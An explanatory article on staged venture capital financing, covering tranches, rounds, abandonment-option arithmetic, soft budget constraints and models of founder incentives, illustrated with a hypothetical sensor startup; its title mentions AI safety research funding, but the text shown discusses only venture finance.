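# Staged venture financing as a way to stop failing projects, and its use in funding AI safety research

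## How venture capital is paid out in stages

Venture capital is money that specialist investment firms put into young companies in exchange for part ownership. Banks rarely lend to these companies because they own little that a lender could seize and often have nothing to sell yet. For *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) collected the contracts behind 213 venture investments in 119 companies. In nearly two fifths of the cases, the company had no revenue.

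About 500,000 companies start up in the United States each year, but only about 1,000 of them receive a first round of venture capital, according to *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015). Venture-backed companies still account for roughly half of the country's initial public offerings. Even professional investors are poor at picking successful companies at the start. At one large and successful venture firm, the scores that partners gave each company when they first invested had a correlation of only 0.1 with how the company later performed, and nearly 60 percent of the investments returned less than the firm had put in.

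An investor who can foresee so little has good reason to pay out a project's money in several parts, and to decide before each part, based on what has happened so far, whether to continue or stop. This is called staging.

### The fund and its managers

A venture firm mostly invests other people's money. *Engineering a Venture Capital Market* (Gilson, 2002) lists the usual suppliers as pension funds, banks, insurance companies, endowments and foundations. These investors join a partnership, the venture fund, as limited partners, who supply the capital but stay out of day-to-day management, including the choice of companies. When they sign up, they know the fund's general strategy but not which companies it will back. The managers, who form the general partner, typically contribute 1 percent of the capital and control all of it.

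According to Gilson's 2002 figures, the managers are paid an annual fee of about 2.5 percent of the money the investors have promised, plus about 20 percent of the profits. On a $100 million fund, the fee is $2.5 million a year. If the fund pays out $250 million, the profit is $150 million and the managers' share is $30 million. They typically receive this share only after the investors have recovered what they put in.

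The fund also has a fixed life, usually ten years, after which the managers must liquidate it. Sahlman (1990), in *The Structure and Governance of Venture-Capital Organizations*, counts this limit among the safeguards that stop managers from taking advantage of their investors, along with the pay package and a rule requiring the fund to distribute its proceeds. The limit also puts pressure on the companies. Managers start raising their next fund around the middle of the current one, largely on the basis of its results so far, so they want each company to reach a stock market listing or a sale to another firm reasonably soon. Both exits are common, though their proportions vary over time. Gilson reports 396 listings and 628 sales of venture-backed companies between 1984 and 1990, then 1,059 listings and 524 sales between 1991 and 1996. A company that survives without growing offers neither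 exit, so it is of little use to a fund that must be liquidated on schedule.

The fund's own investors also pay in stages. *Governance Through Exit* (Litvak, 2004) describes how they hand over the promised capital as the fund needs it, and typically have at least three years during which they can still walk away. Financial penalties in the partnership agreement discourage them from leaving.

### One company, from seed money to a second round

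A venture fund receives shares in exchange for its money. A share is a unit of ownership, so someone who holds 2 million of a company's 10 million shares owns a fifth of it. Founders usually hold common shares. Venture funds nearly always ask for preferred shares, whose holders get their money back before common shareholders receive anything if the company closes or sells for a low price. Holders can normally convert preferred shares into common shares when that would pay better. Kaplan and Stromberg found convertible preferred shares in 204 of the 213 financings they studied.

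Suppose two engineers start a company, Pipewright, to make a cheap sensor that clamps onto a water main and listens for leaks. They estimate in their business plan that they will need $20 million before sales cover costs. They start with 8 million common shares between them and look for seed money, the small first sum that gets a company going. This money often comes from wealthy individuals known as business angels (Schertler 2000, *Venture Capital Contracts*). Pipewright's angels pay $1 million for 2 million preferred shares at 50 cents each. The angels now own a fifth of the company, which is worth $5 million at that price.

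The money lasts about fifteen months, and in that time the angels find out whether the engineers can build a sensor that works on a test pipe. Gilson gives a working prototype as an example of a first milestone because it shows that the company can turn its science into a product.

The prototype works, and four months before the cash runs out, the founders start talking to venture funds. One agrees to invest $5 million at $1 a share, twice what the angels paid. (Several funds usually share such an investment, with a median of four in Kaplan and Stromberg's sample, but this example uses one.) The fund receives 5 million new preferred shares, a third of the company. The founders' stake falls from 80 percent to 53 percent, but its value on paper doubles to $8 million. The fund pays $3 million at once and promises the other $2 million when a water utility signs up for a paid trial.

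After a utility signs, the company receives the $2 million and installs its sensors under real streets. When the trial goes well, the fund and some new investors put in another $14 million at $2 a share, which leaves the founders with 36 percent of the company.

| Payment | Amount | Spending per month | How long it lasts | What investors learn meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed money | $1 million | $65,000 | About 15 months | Whether the sensor works on a test pipe |
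| First round, paid at signing | $3 million | $250,000 | 12 months | Whether any utility will pay for a trial |
| First round, paid after the utility signs | $2 million | $250,000 | 8 months | Whether the sensor finds leaks under real streets |
| Second round | $14 million | $700,000 | 20 months | Whether other utilities buy at a price that covers costs |

The $20 million lasts the company about four and a half years, and investors pay 70 percent of it only after the sensor has been shown to work in use, nearly three years in. If the prototype had failed, the angels would have lost $1 million and investors would have kept the other $19 million.

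Pipewright's history illustrates the main terms used in the literature on staging. A round is a separately negotiated financing, with a new price and often new investors. A tranche is an instalment of one agreed financing, such as the $2 million that depended on the utility's signature, which the investor releases when conditions fixed in advance are met. A milestone is a result named in advance that triggers the release of money, in this case the signature. Interim results are everything investors learn before the next payment, including milestones and the many things no contract mentions, such as how the founders handle a late supplier. The continuation decision is the investor's choice, at the end of a stage, to pay for the next one or stop.

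Kaplan and Stromberg distinguish a tranche, whose price and terms are already fixed by contract, from a new round, whose price and terms are still open. Investors in their sample committed a median of $4.5 million per round and paid a median of $3.6 million at closing. The difference, left for later tranches, was particularly large in first rounds. A round typically provides just enough money to reach the next milestones in the company's business plan, but reaching them often gives the founders only a good negotiating position. Gilson points out that existing investors expect to take part in later rounds, and usually hold a right of first refusal, but often have no contractual duty to invest even when the company has done everything in its plan.

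### Staging as a means of control

Staging is described as a way to control founders as well as to limit losses. That description goes back to a 1990 article by Sahlman, which used trade data and field research to describe how venture firms are organised and what their contracts contain. Schertler, surveying the field ten years later, credits the article with the view that staging is the most important mechanism for getting founders to perform, because after each stage the investor can abandon a company that has missed its targets. Pipewright's founders, for example, know from the first day that they will have to ask for more money in fifteen months.

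According to Sahlman's figures, as Gilson reports them, venture funds put about a third of their capital into new investments and two thirds into later rounds of companies they already partly own. Most of their capital therefore depends on decisions about whether to keep funding a company.

Later researchers built on this account. *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995), for example, tested predictions about staging on a random sample of 794 venture-backed firms. *Team Production in Venture Capital Investing*, a case study of the Silicon Valley startup GO Corporation, accepts that the investor's power to abandon is important but treats it as only a partial explanation of why both sides want to work this way.

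### Three ways a venture stops

If things go wrong for Pipewright during its first round, the investors' funding can stop the company in three ways, which differ in how much anyone has to decide.

The fund can withhold a tranche. If no utility signs up for a trial, the fund keeps the $2 million that depended on it, and Pipewright has twelve months of cash instead of twenty. The reason for stopping is written in the contract, and the founders can argue about whether they met the condition. A company can end this way only if its round came in tranches, which seems to be true of a minority. Gilson, citing an earlier version of Kaplan and Stromberg's study, reports that about 15 percent of rounds tied part of the money to explicit conditions.

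The existing investors can decline the next round. Suppose a utility does sign and the fund pays the $2 million, but the trial then shows that the sensor misses half the leaks in plastic pipe. Sixteen months into the round, Pipewright has $1 million left, enough for four months. The founders approach new funds, which all ask whether the present fund is investing again. When they learn that it isn't, they usually decline too, because the present fund has watched the company for over a year and they have only seen a slide deck. Fluck, Garrison and Myers (2005), in *Venture Capital Contracting and Syndication*, describe the refusal as a strong negative signal that will probably deter other investors, and write that in practice, existing investors who decide to stay out are usually deciding to shut the firm down.

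Finally, the board of directors can sell or close the company while it still has cash. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves the main strategic decisions, though the largest steps, such as selling most of the assets, sometimes also need a shareholders' vote. Whether investors can force a sale or closure depends on how many directors they choose. Gilson says investors commonly have the right to name a majority. Fluck and colleagues conclude from the contracts Kaplan and Stromberg studied that investors rarely control a majority, though their control grows when progress is unsatisfactory. If Fluck and colleagues are right, a fund that wants to close a company against the founders' wishes will often need the votes of directors it did not appoint.

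A sale divides founders and investors, because preferred shares pay out first. If a larger firm offers $9 million for Pipewright after the first round, the angels and the fund take back the $6 million they put in and the founders keep $3 million. In 82 of Kaplan and Stromberg's 213 financings the investors held a stronger version, participating preferred, which returns the original sum and then also takes a proportional share of the rest; under those terms the founders would keep $1.6 million. If the company closes and its equipment and patents fetch $600,000, the founders get nothing. (At a price of $60 million everyone would convert to common shares, and the founders would collect $32 million.)

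Of the three routes, refusing to renew is the usual one. The evidence for this comes mainly from how the contracts work, because a count of closures would have trouble separating the routes. Pipewright's board, for example, will eventually vote to wind the company up, but by then the fund will already have ended it by not investing, without having to call a meeting or give the founders a reason. Investors can stop a company by doing nothing because each stage's cash runs out on a certain date, and the company can continue past it only if somebody agrees a price, signs a contract and sends money.

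If the fund had paid the whole $20 million at the start, Pipewright would instead continue by default, with enough in the bank to pay salaries for years. An investor who lost faith after the plastic-pipe result would need a majority of the board to get any of the money back.

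## What the right to stop is worth

Economists call the right to stop paying after seeing an interim result an abandonment option. An investor can estimate the option's value before paying for anything. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf show how with a simple example.

A startup needs $11 million to bring its product to market. It has a 1 percent chance of being worth $1 billion and a 99 percent chance of being worth nothing. An investor who spends the $11 million would get back $10 million on average (1 percent of $1 billion), so the project is a bad bet.

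Now suppose the founders can first run an experiment that has a 10 percent chance of going well. A good result would raise the startup's chance of success to 10 percent, and a bad one would lower it to zero. The overall chance is still 1 percent (10 percent of 10 percent), but the investor now learns the result before spending the $11 million. After a good result, the project is worth $100 million minus the $11 million it still needs, or $89 million. After a bad result, the investor doesn't fund it. A 10 percent chance of $89 million is worth $8.9 million, so the experiment is worth running if it costs less than that.

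An investor who rightly refuses to spend $11 million on a project can still be right to spend several million on testing it first, because nine times out of ten the $11 million is then never spent. If the experiment costs $2 million, the investor spends $3.1 million on average ($2 million for certain, plus a 10 percent chance of spending $11 million) and still gets back $10 million on average.

The example treats the experiment as an extra cost. The case for staging is stronger when the first stage is work the company has to do anyway, as it is in many startups. Pipewright, for instance, had to build a prototype. Suppose the first $1 million of the original $11 million yields the same information as the experiment. The investor then spends that $1 million for certain and the other $10 million one time in ten, an average of $2 million. Staging turns an expected loss of $1 million into an expected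 gain of $8 million.

### The general formula

Let X be the cost of the first stage, Y the cost of the second, and V what the company is worth if it succeeds. Let g be the chance of good news from the first stage, h the chance of success after good news, and b the chance of success after bad news. If the investor would continue after good news and stop after bad news, the project is worth

g × (hV − Y) − X

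With the numbers above, this is 0.1 × ($100 million − $11 million) − X, or $8.9 million minus the cost of the experiment.

The investor might also want to continue after bad news, or to stop even after good news. A version that covers every case is

g × max(hV − Y, 0) + (1 − g) × max(bV − Y, 0) − X

The term max(hV − Y, 0) is hV − Y when that is positive and zero otherwise. The two zeros in the formula represent the abandonment option, since an investor who can stop never has to accept a losing second stage.

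Skipping the test and deciding on the second stage straight away is worth max(pV − Y, 0), where p = gh + (1 − g)b is the overall chance of success. The test is worth paying for only if the staged project is worth more than this.

### When a test is worth nothing

The experiment in the example is unusually informative because bad news rules out success. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf measure how informative an experiment is by the gap between hV and bV, which are what the finished project would be worth on average after good news and after bad news. The table below keeps their project and the 10 percent chance of good news, and varies only how much the news changes the chance of success. The overall chance of success has to stay at 1 percent, so the chance after good news determines the chance after bad news.

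| Chance of success after good news | Chance of success after bad news | Gap between hV and bV | Value of the project after good news | What the experiment is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | $100 million | $89 million | $8.9 million |
| 5% | 0.56% | $44 million | $39 million | $3.9 million |
| 2% | 0.89% | $11 million | $9 million | $0.9 million |
| 1.05% | 0.99% | $0.6 million | −$0.5 million | Nothing |
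| 1% | 1% | None | −$1 million | Nothing |

In the last row, the experiment is worthless because the investor learns nothing from it. In the row above, the investor does learn something, but an $11 million outlay needs at least a 1.1 percent chance at $1 billion to break even, and even a good result leaves the chance below that. The investor would refuse the project both before the experiment and after it, whatever the result.

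A test can also be wasted on a project that is too good. Suppose the second stage costs $4 million instead of $11 million. The project is now worth funding without any test, since it returns $10 million on average. Suppose the investor still runs the experiment from the second row, after which the odds are either 5 percent or 0.56 percent. Even after bad news, the project returns $5.6 million on average for $4 million, so the investor goes ahead either way and has wasted the cost of the experiment. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf prove that this happens whenever the second stage is worth paying for even after bad news.

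A stage is therefore worth paying for as a test only if some result would change what the investor does next. An investor can check this without knowing the probabilities by writing down beforehand which result would make them stop. If Pipewright's fund intended to pay for the street trial whether or not a utility signed up, making $2 million depend on the signature would not help the fund decide anything.

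Tests are also worth most when the investor is close to undecided about continuing. If the second stage costs $4 million, the fully revealing experiment from the first row is worth $3.6 million. Its value rises to $9 million if the second stage costs $10 million, where the untested project breaks even, and falls to $5 million if it costs $50 million. At $100 million the experiment is worth nothing, because even a good result would not justify funding the second stage.

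### Why investors have to pay to learn

The best evidence that investors can't tell good companies from bad ones at the start comes from *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014). The paper uses the internal records of one successful venture firm that had invested more than $1 billion over a decade. The 0.1 correlation mentioned earlier, between the partners' first scores and the companies' later performance, comes from these records. There was also no statistically significant difference between the scores of the investments that did extremely well and those of the investments that failed or did only moderately well.

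The records cover only companies the firm chose to fund, so the partners could still have been good at rejecting hopeless applicants despite the low correlation. But staging concerns companies an investor has already decided to back, and for those the first impression was close to useless.

The firm lost money on 62 percent of its investments and made more than five times its money on 10 percent. Kerr and colleagues studied companies across the whole American industry that received their first early-stage venture money between 1985 and 2009. About 55 percent ended at a loss, while 6 percent returned more than five times the investment and produced about half of all the money returned. The industry figures are estimates because many sale prices are missing. For example, the researchers assumed that a company sold for an undisclosed price had fetched 1.5 times what investors put in. They report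 that other plausible assumptions gave similar results.

These returns resemble the $11 million example, with many failures and a few successes that pay for everything. The formula is harder to apply to a real company, though, because nobody knows its chance of success or how much it would be worth if it succeeded. Kerr and colleagues make this point using the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the odds are known, as in roulette, and uncertainty, where they aren't. The formula therefore seems more useful for comparing ways to test a project than for putting an exact price on it.

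Kerr and colleagues also used census data to see how venture-backed companies fare over a longer period. They matched companies that received venture capital between 1986 and 1997 with companies of the same industry, starting year and initial size that did not. By 2007, 75 percent of the venture-backed companies had shut down, compared with 66 percent of the others. The surviving venture-backed companies employed 3.6 times as many people as the whole venture-backed group had at the start, while the survivors in the comparison group employed two thirds as many as their whole group had at the start. One would expect this if investors stop weak companies and put more money into strong ones. However, venture funds also choose companies with more room to grow, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

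### What happened when early tests became cheaper

A cheaper test can make much larger projects worth starting. In the $11 million example, the project is only just worth starting if the test costs $8.9 million. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf calculate that if the test costs $5.5 million instead, the project is worth starting even with a second stage that costs as much as $45 million. The $3.4 million saving supports an extra $34 million of later spending because the investor pays for the test every time but for the second stage only one time in ten.

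Their real example is TerraPower, a nuclear energy startup backed by Bill Gates. A test reactor can cost up to $4 billion, far too much to spend on finding out whether a new design works. Supercomputers let engineers simulate the inside of a reactor and discard bad designs first, so investors could afford to fund an initial investigation.

Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, studied such a change across many companies. In 2006 Amazon began renting out storage and computing power over the internet. Until then, a new web company had to buy servers for the customers it hoped to attract. Afterwards it could rent a small amount and add more if customers came. Renting costs more per unit in the long run, and Dropbox, a file-storage company founded in 2007, eventually moved from Amazon to its own machines. But a company that rents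 can put off the large purchase until it knows whether anyone wants the product.

The researchers studied 8,961 American startups that received their first venture money between 2002 and 2010, from 2,815 investors. They split the startups by industry into those that stood to gain from rented computing and those that had little use for it. The first set covered eight groups, including software, online consumer services and retail, and the second included drugs, semiconductors, medical devices and renewable energy. They then compared how investment in the two sets changed after 2005. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced all startups equally, such as a general rise in the supply of venture capital. It assumes that the two sets would otherwise have moved in parallel, and the researchers found no sign of diverging trends before 2006.

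First rounds in the cloud industries became 15 to 27 percent smaller relative to those in other industries, a difference of roughly $670,000 to $1.3 million. Among companies that survived at least three years, the total raised by the third year was no different. This fits the idea that cloud computing lowered the cost of the early test and left the cost of building the full business about the same.

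Investors used the savings to fund more companies. The number receiving a first investment rose from about 375 a year to over 700 in the cloud industries, and from about 350 to 450 in the others. The study estimates that investors already active before 2006 each made about 1.5 extra first investments in the cloud industries every two years, a meaningful increase for a fund that typically backs 10 to 15 companies.

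The evidence that investors also became quicker to abandon companies is less consistent. The table shows the percentage-point change in the cloud industries relative to the others, comparing each investor with its own earlier behaviour. "Established investors" are the 506 that had made at least three investments before 2006.

| Outcome | Average in the sample | Change, all investors | Change, established investors |
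|---|---|---|---|
| Investor takes a board seat at the first round | 14% | −3.0 (not significant) | −5.3 |
| Company later raises more money or is sold or listed | 57% | −1.9 (not significant) | −5.2 |
| Company fails | 51% | +1.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| At least one founder has started a company before | 26% | −4.3 | −5.1 |

Established investors clearly backed a smaller share of their companies a second time, and a larger share failed. Across all investors, the changes in both rates are small enough to be chance. But investors were making first investments in nearly twice as many companies in these industries, so many more companies were stopped after one round even though the rate barely changed. Ewens and colleagues call this style by its industry name, "spray and pray". Investors give many startups a little money and little supervision, then drop most of them.

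A higher failure rate could also mean that investors had started funding worse companies. The researchers test for this by looking at how much a company's value rises between rounds. In their example, the second round costs $10 million and buys a 40 percent chance of $100 million, so a company that reaches it is worth $30 million before the new money arrives. If the first round costs $4 million, investors need at least a 13.3 percent chance of reaching the second ($4 million divided by $30 million). If it costs $2 million, they need only 6.7 percent, so a company with a 10 percent chance can now get funded. That company is worth $3 million after the first round, and its value rises tenfold to $30 million if it reaches the second. The value of a company with a 20 percent chance would rise fivefold, from $6 million to $30 million.

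Long shots that survive should therefore show unusually large jumps in value, unlike companies that are merely worse. Ewens and colleagues found that the jumps grew by nearly 20 percent in the cloud industries relative to other industries, which favours the long-shot explanation. They could calculate the jump for only 1,066 companies because valuations are often private.

The results held when the researchers left out 2009, the worst year of the financial crisis for venture capital, and when they left out companies connected with smartphone apps. When they assumed, as a test, that the change came a year earlier or later, the main effects were no longer significant. Two of the three researchers advise and invest in Correlation Ventures, a venture fund that supplied some of the data.

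### Why money leaves fields with costly tests

Venture funds don't have enough money to back every project worth more than it costs, so they have to rank projects. The price and quality of each project's early test weigh heavily in the ranking.

The return on the $11 million project depends on how much the experiment costs and how much it reveals. In the first of three versions, a $500,000 experiment gives the fully revealing result. The investor spends $1.6 million on average, counting the 10 percent chance of paying for the second stage, and gets back $10 million on average, or $6.25 for each dollar spent. In the second version, the same experiment costs $5 million, and the return falls to $1.64 per dollar. In the third, the experiment costs $500,000 again, but good news raises the chance of success to only 2 percent, and the return is $1.25 per dollar. All three are worth funding, but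 a fund that can find enough projects of the first kind won't fund the other two, even if their products would be equally valuable to the world.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that this happens to whole industries. The pension funds and endowments that supply most venture capital often decide how much to provide for reasons unrelated to the available ideas, so the total is slow to grow when new opportunities appear. If tests become cheaper in one field, money moves there from fields where tests are still expensive, regardless of how important each field is to society or how many good ideas it has.

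Kerr and colleagues use renewable energy as their main example. Investors can't tell whether a new way of making fuel or electricity is economical until someone builds a full-sized plant. Venture funds invested heavily in biofuels and solar power for a short time, then largely moved to energy software and efficiency, where they could learn more for less money. Drug development also has long and expensive tests, yet life sciences received 27 percent of American venture money in 2010. Kerr and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the pharmaceutical industry, which buys promising drugs partway through development. An investor in a biotechnology company can therefore be paid for a good interim result without financing the rest of the drug's development.

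The cloud computing study supports a milder version of the argument: over the years it covers, fields with costly tests received a smaller share of investment, but not less money. First investments in the industries that gained nothing from the cloud still rose by almost a third, and Ewens and colleagues found no sign that funds specialising in those industries had more trouble raising money. The industries' share of all first investments fell from about 48 percent to about 39 percent, based on the study's rounded yearly figures.

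Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that universities or governments are better placed to do the work when the early tests cost too much for profit-seeking investors but the benefits to society would be large.

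## Why founders keep going and how withheld money restrains them

The arithmetic of the abandonment option assumes the investor sees a true result at the end of each stage. But the founders run the experiment, spend the investor's money on it and report the result. They usually know more about its progress than the investor does, and they often want to continue when the investor should stop.

Suppose that after the trial in which Pipewright's sensor missed half the leaks in plastic pipe, a fix would use up the whole $14 million of the planned second round and have a 5 percent chance of producing a company worth $100 million. Spending the $14 million would produce $5 million of value on average, so the investors should stop. But the founders would put in none of the money, and the 36 percent of the company they would own after the round would be worth $1.8 million on average. If the company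 closes instead, their common shares are worth nothing.

The founders would have reasons to continue even if the fix had no chance. They would draw salaries for another twenty months, learn things that help them in their next job, and put off telling people that the company had failed. Economists call these gains private benefits, meaning whatever a founder gains from continuing a project, regardless of its prospects. Because of them, an investor can't simply ask the founders whether to continue, or fully trust their results, which they may exaggerate.

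### Why a funder pays again

An investor who understands all this may still have sound financial reasons to fund another stage of a bad project. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, explain why with a model of a bank that lends to founders with either good or poor projects. A good project needs one payment and one period to finish, while a poor one needs two of each. The founders know which type they have, but the bank finds out only after making the first payment.

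The figures below are invented to fit the model, with payments of $1 million and periods of a year.

| | Good project | Poor project, stopped after a year | Poor project, finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank pays | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| Bank gets back | $1.4 million | Nothing | $1.5 million |
| Bank's profit | $400,000 | −$1 million | −$500,000 |
| Founder's private benefit | $200,000 | −$100,000 | $200,000 |

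Once the bank has spent the first $1 million on a poor project, it can stop and lose all of it, or pay a second million, get $1.5 million back and halve the loss. The bank pays, because the second million is a good investment on its own. But the whole project costs $2 million and produces only $1.7 million, even counting the founder's private benefit, so nobody should have started it.

Founders of poor projects can work this out in advance. They gain $200,000 if they finish and lose $100,000 if the bank stops them after a year, because they never recover the effort of setting up the project. They therefore apply only if they expect the second payment. Suppose seven founders have good projects and three have poor ones. If all ten apply, the bank earns $2.8 million on the good projects and loses $1.5 million on the poor ones. If it could convince everyone that it would stop poor projects after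 a year, the three would stay away and it would keep the whole $2.8 million. But once the three have received their first $1 million each, the bank would lose $3 million by stopping them and only $1.5 million by letting them finish, so they don't believe it would stop them.

For the threat to work, founders must also expect to lose from starting a project that gets stopped. If a year of salary and experience is worth more to a founder than the effort of setting up, she gains even if the bank stops her project. Dewatripont and Maskin find that poor projects then get their first payment however firm the bank is about stopping them. This situation may well be common among startups, whose founders usually pay themselves from the first round.

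Economists call it a soft budget constraint when a funder can't refuse more money to a project it should not have to rescue. János Kornai used the idea to explain that state firms in socialist countries ran up losses because their managers knew the state would cover them. Most explanations for these bailouts were political, such as the state's wish to avoid unemployment. Dewatripont and Maskin show that a lender interested only in profit can behave the same way, and Maskin (1996) notes that market economies also suffer from the problem, though much less.

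A funder that cares about more than profit is even less likely to stop a poor project. Suppose a second $1 million investment would return only $900,000. The bank would stop funding the project, but a planner who also counts the founder's $200,000 private benefit would continue, because the total benefit is $1.1 million.

Dewatripont and Maskin's remedy is to divide the money between two banks, so that the first has nothing left for a second payment and must persuade the other to make it. The value of a finished poor project depends on how well the first bank supervised it. The second bank can't see that, and it wants part of the return in exchange for its money. The first bank therefore keeps less of what its supervision produces, so it supervises less, and the finished project is worth less, perhaps $900,000 instead of $1.5 million. At that value nobody pays the second million. Founders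 with poor projects know this and don't apply.

Refusing to refinance also harms some projects that deserve patience. Dewatripont and Maskin add to their model a very profitable project that takes two periods but looks like a poor one after the first. If lenders are small and expect any unfinished project to be poor, they refuse to refinance it. Capable founders foresee this and choose quick, moderately profitable projects instead, which confirms the lenders' expectation. With large lenders, the same economy can have a different outcome, in which capable founders choose the long projects and the profits from these cover the losses on poor ones. If enough founders are capable and the long projects are profitable enough, everyone is at least as well off under this second outcome. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that the second outcome resembles German and Japanese finance and the first resembles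 American and British finance, though they call their model highly stylised.

The model implies that paying in stages is not enough to make a venture fund's threat to refuse more money believable. Venture funds keep most of their capital for later rounds, which puts them in the position of the single large bank. A fund is closer to the two-bank arrangement when it can't or won't pay for the next round without new investors.

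### An inside investor with a fixed share

New investors have their own difficulty, because they have to rely on what the existing investor tells them. Suppose a fund owns 25 percent of a company that needs another $10 million, and the fund knows that the company will be worth only $6 million after spending it. If the company closes now, the fund gets nothing. If the fund can persuade outsiders that the company will be worth $20 million, they will pay $10 million for half of it. The fund's stake shrinks to 12.5 percent, but that is worth $750,000, and it came at the outsiders' expense. (A fund that supplied all the new money itself would have the opposite temptation, to talk the company down and get its shares cheaply.)

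Admati and Pfleiderer (1994), in *Robust Financial Contracting and the Role of Venture Capitalists*, show that one kind of contract removes the problem. The inside investor receives a fixed fraction of whatever the project pays and supplies the same fraction of all later investment. In the example, the fund would put in $2.5 million of the $10 million and end up with a quarter of a $6 million company, or $1.5 million. It would lose $1 million by continuing, so it refuses. If the company will be worth $20 million, the fund gets $5 million for its $2.5 million, so it continues. The price of the new shares doesn't affect the fund, because it buys a quarter of them and owns a quarter of the company before and after. It therefore has no reason to mislead anyone about their value.

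Admati and Pfleiderer prove that this is the only contract under which an inside investor always makes the best decision about whether to continue. They also find that without such an investor, the securities a founder chooses to offer are unlikely to reveal everything she knows, which may lead to too much investment.

Actual venture contracts only approximate this. Existing investors often buy enough of each new round to keep their percentage, as the theorem requires. But funds nearly always hold convertible preferred shares, which are paid first when a company sells for little. A fund with a quarter of the shares may receive most of the proceeds from a $6 million sale but a quarter of the proceeds from a $100 million one. Because its fraction varies with the sale price, the fund may still favour a safe early sale over a risky continuation, or the reverse. The solution also requires an insider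 who knows what the founder knows, and getting that knowledge takes time and money.

### Founders who could renegotiate

Founders can also exploit their position in a strong project. Once investors have sunk their money into a company that can't function without its founders, the founders can threaten to leave unless the investors accept a smaller share. Investors who foresee this may refuse to fund the company.

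Neher (1999), in *Staged Financing*, treats payment in stages as a response to this threat. In his model, paying for the whole venture at the start would be efficient, but the founder can't commit not to renegotiate later. Early payments build up collateral (assets that keep some value for the investor whatever the founder does), which supports the later payments.

If Pipewright's investors had paid for the whole project before it owned anything useful, the two engineers could have offered them almost nothing and threatened to leave if they refused, because no one else understood the sensor. Suppose instead that the first $1 million produces a prototype and patents that another team could develop and that would sell for $1.5 million. The engineers can't push the investors' claim below that amount, because the investors would do better to sell. The investors can then risk a further payment,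 which produces more assets. A founder who threatens to leave partway through would also give up any money not yet paid.

This reason for staging applies even to a venture that everyone knows is profitable and that investors have no reason to test. But Smirnov and Wait (2007), in *Staged Financing with a Variable Return*, study the same threat without restricting how fast collateral can grow, and find that some profitable projects still go unfunded, even if the founder has her own money or waiting causes no loss. Young companies also tend to own little that anyone else wants. In the earlier example, Pipewright's equipment and patents sold for $600,000 after investors had put in $6 million. For a company like that, the founders' need for the next payment probably protects investors better than the collateral does.

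### Paying for a search whose odds are falling

Many projects have no half-finished product to show. A team looking for a drug, for example, may search for years, and at any point it has either found one or not. In *Venture Capital Financing, Moral Hazard, and Learning*, Bergemann and Hege (1997) study how to fund such a search when the founder can spend the money on something else.

In their model a project is either good or bad, and at the start nobody knows which, including the founder. A good project has a chance q of succeeding in each period that it receives funding. A bad one never succeeds. Let a be the current belief, meaning the probability that the project is good. After a period of funding without success, the belief falls to

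a(1 − q) / (1 − aq)

The numerator is the chance that the project is good but failed this time, and the denominator is the total chance of failure, whether the project is good or bad.

Suppose q is 0.2, the belief starts at 0.5, success pays $100 million and each period costs $4 million. The project has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in the first period. If it fails, the belief drops to 0.4 divided by 0.9, or about 0.44. The table shows the project over a run of failures, with amounts in millions of dollars.

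| Period | Belief at the start | Expected payoff of the period | Left for the founder after the investor recovers 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 8.9 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 3.5 | −0.5 |

A period is worth funding as long as the expected payoff is at least $4 million, which requires a belief of at least 0.2. The belief is high enough at the start of each of the first seven periods but too low at the start of the eighth. If nobody could misuse the money, the efficient policy would be to fund seven periods and then stop.

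But the founder controls the money and can divert each $4 million to her own ends instead of putting it into the search. She will put it into the search only if her share of a success is worth at least $4 million on average, and the investor also needs to get back $4 million on average for each payment. The period's expected payoff therefore has to reach $8 million, which requires a belief of at least 0.4. In the third period the expected payoff is $7.8 million. After the investor's $4 million, the founder would get $3.8 million, so she would rather divert the money. The investor knows this and stops funding after two periods.

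Stopping a good project after two periods instead of seven loses much of its value. A good project has a 79 percent chance of succeeding within seven periods but only a 36 percent chance within two. If we ignore the cost of waiting, the project is worth $17.6 million with seven periods of funding and $10.4 million with two.

In general, let c be the cost of a period divided by q (here 4/0.2, or 20) and let R be the payoff. It is efficient to stop funding when the belief falls below c/R. When both the investor and the founder have to be paid out of each period's expected payoff, funding stops when the belief falls below 2c/R, twice the efficient threshold.

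Diversion can mean shirking as well as theft. Bergemann and Hege point out that the mathematics is the same if the search requires effort that the founder would prefer not to make. In *The Financing of Innovation* (2001), they add that governments, universities and research foundations have the same problem when they decide whether to renew a grant.

### What the founder gains by waiting

The example simplifies by treating each period as the founder's only chance to divert money. In the full models she looks ahead, which gives her two more reasons to delay. First, success ends the funding, so working honestly risks losing future payments. Second, money she diverts isn't spent on the search and can't produce bad news, so she knows the project's chances are as good as before.

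Suppose the investor can't see where the money goes in the two funded periods. An honest founder expects $6 million from the first period and, if that fails, $4.9 million from the second. Since the first fails 90 percent of the time, she expects $10.4 million in total.

If the founder keeps the first $4 million, the investor sees only that nothing succeeded, lowers the belief to 0.44 and pays for a second period, in which she receives 55 percent of any payoff. She knows that no search took place and that the belief should still be 0.5, so to her this share is worth $5.5 million. Keeping the first payment and working in the second period therefore brings her $9.5 million. She still does better by being honest, but only by $0.9 million, compared with $2 million when the first period is considered alone.

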